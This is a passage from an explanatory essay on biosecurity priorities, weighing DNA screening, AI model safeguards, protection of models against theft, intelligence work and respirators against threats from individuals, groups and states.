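User checks and DNA screening are especially weak against insiders. A company that sells DNA can ask who the customer is and check whether the order matches a dangerous pathogen, but a scientist at a respected laboratory can give good answers on both points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the AI model less effective. DNA screening may also become less effective against outsiders. Hendrycks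 and colleagues noted in 2023 that benchtop machines could let people make DNA without ordering it from a company that screens orders.

Security against theft works differently because whoever steals a model may not be the one who uses it. A state or criminal group might steal a model for reasons unrelated to weapons and then sell it, leak it or lose control of it, as the US National Security Agency lost control of the hacking tool behind WannaCry. Thousands of less capable attackers could then use it. Protecting models from theft therefore also reduces the risk from individuals, even though almost none of them could steal one. Google DeepMind's reasoning suggests that a model which mainly helps poorly resourced attackers with weapons needs less protection from highly capable thieves, since those attackers couldn't steal it themselves, but that holds only if the thief keeps the model.

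Intelligence work is probably most effective against groups, because their members have to recruit, communicate and buy things. Montague would prioritise it over access controls because he thinks only large programmes could develop a global threat. Snyder-Beattie also wants governments to spend more on intelligence and on disrupting plots, but alongside DNA screening and better safeguards in AI models, because he expects most of the danger to come from attackers with fairly few resources.

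### The largest risk and the most easily reduced risk

The best place to spend money or effort depends on how much risk a measure can remove, so it may not be the class that poses the most risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that states account for 60 percent of the risk and individuals for 40 percent. If refusals by AI models and DNA screening can halve the risk from individuals, they remove 20 percent of the total. If a new system for inspecting laboratories can cut the risk from states by a tenth, it removes 6 percent. The measures against individuals would then be the better choice unless they cost more than about three times as much.

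There is some evidence that the risk from weak attackers is relatively easy to reduce. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts thought that if AI gave some non-experts new abilities, measures could reduce the resulting risk. Snyder-Beattie, who puts non-state attackers first, calls it a nice coincidence that measures against them may also be among the most practical. States, by contrast, have failed for decades to agree on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

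This coincidence deserves some suspicion, because people who work on DNA screening or AI safeguards may come to see the attackers they can stop as the most important ones. An AI company has an even stronger reason to concentrate on weak attackers, since it can refuse to help them but can't negotiate a treaty or deter a government. Its framework may be a sensible guide to its own decisions, but that doesn't make it evidence that individuals pose a greater total risk than states. A government that copied the company's priorities would neglect work that only governments can do, such as negotiating treaties and deterring other states.

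Protection against the disease itself avoids much of this problem. In *The Four Pillars*, Snyder-Beattie recommends protective equipment and changes to buildings that make it harder for pathogens to spread indoors. A good respirator filters the air the same way whether the pathogen came from a lone attacker, a sect, a state or a laboratory accident. Snyder-Beattie thinks today's philanthropic budgets might be enough to protect tens of millions of people and essential workers. But a state that knew about these defences could plan around them more easily than an individual, for example by attacking crops instead of people.
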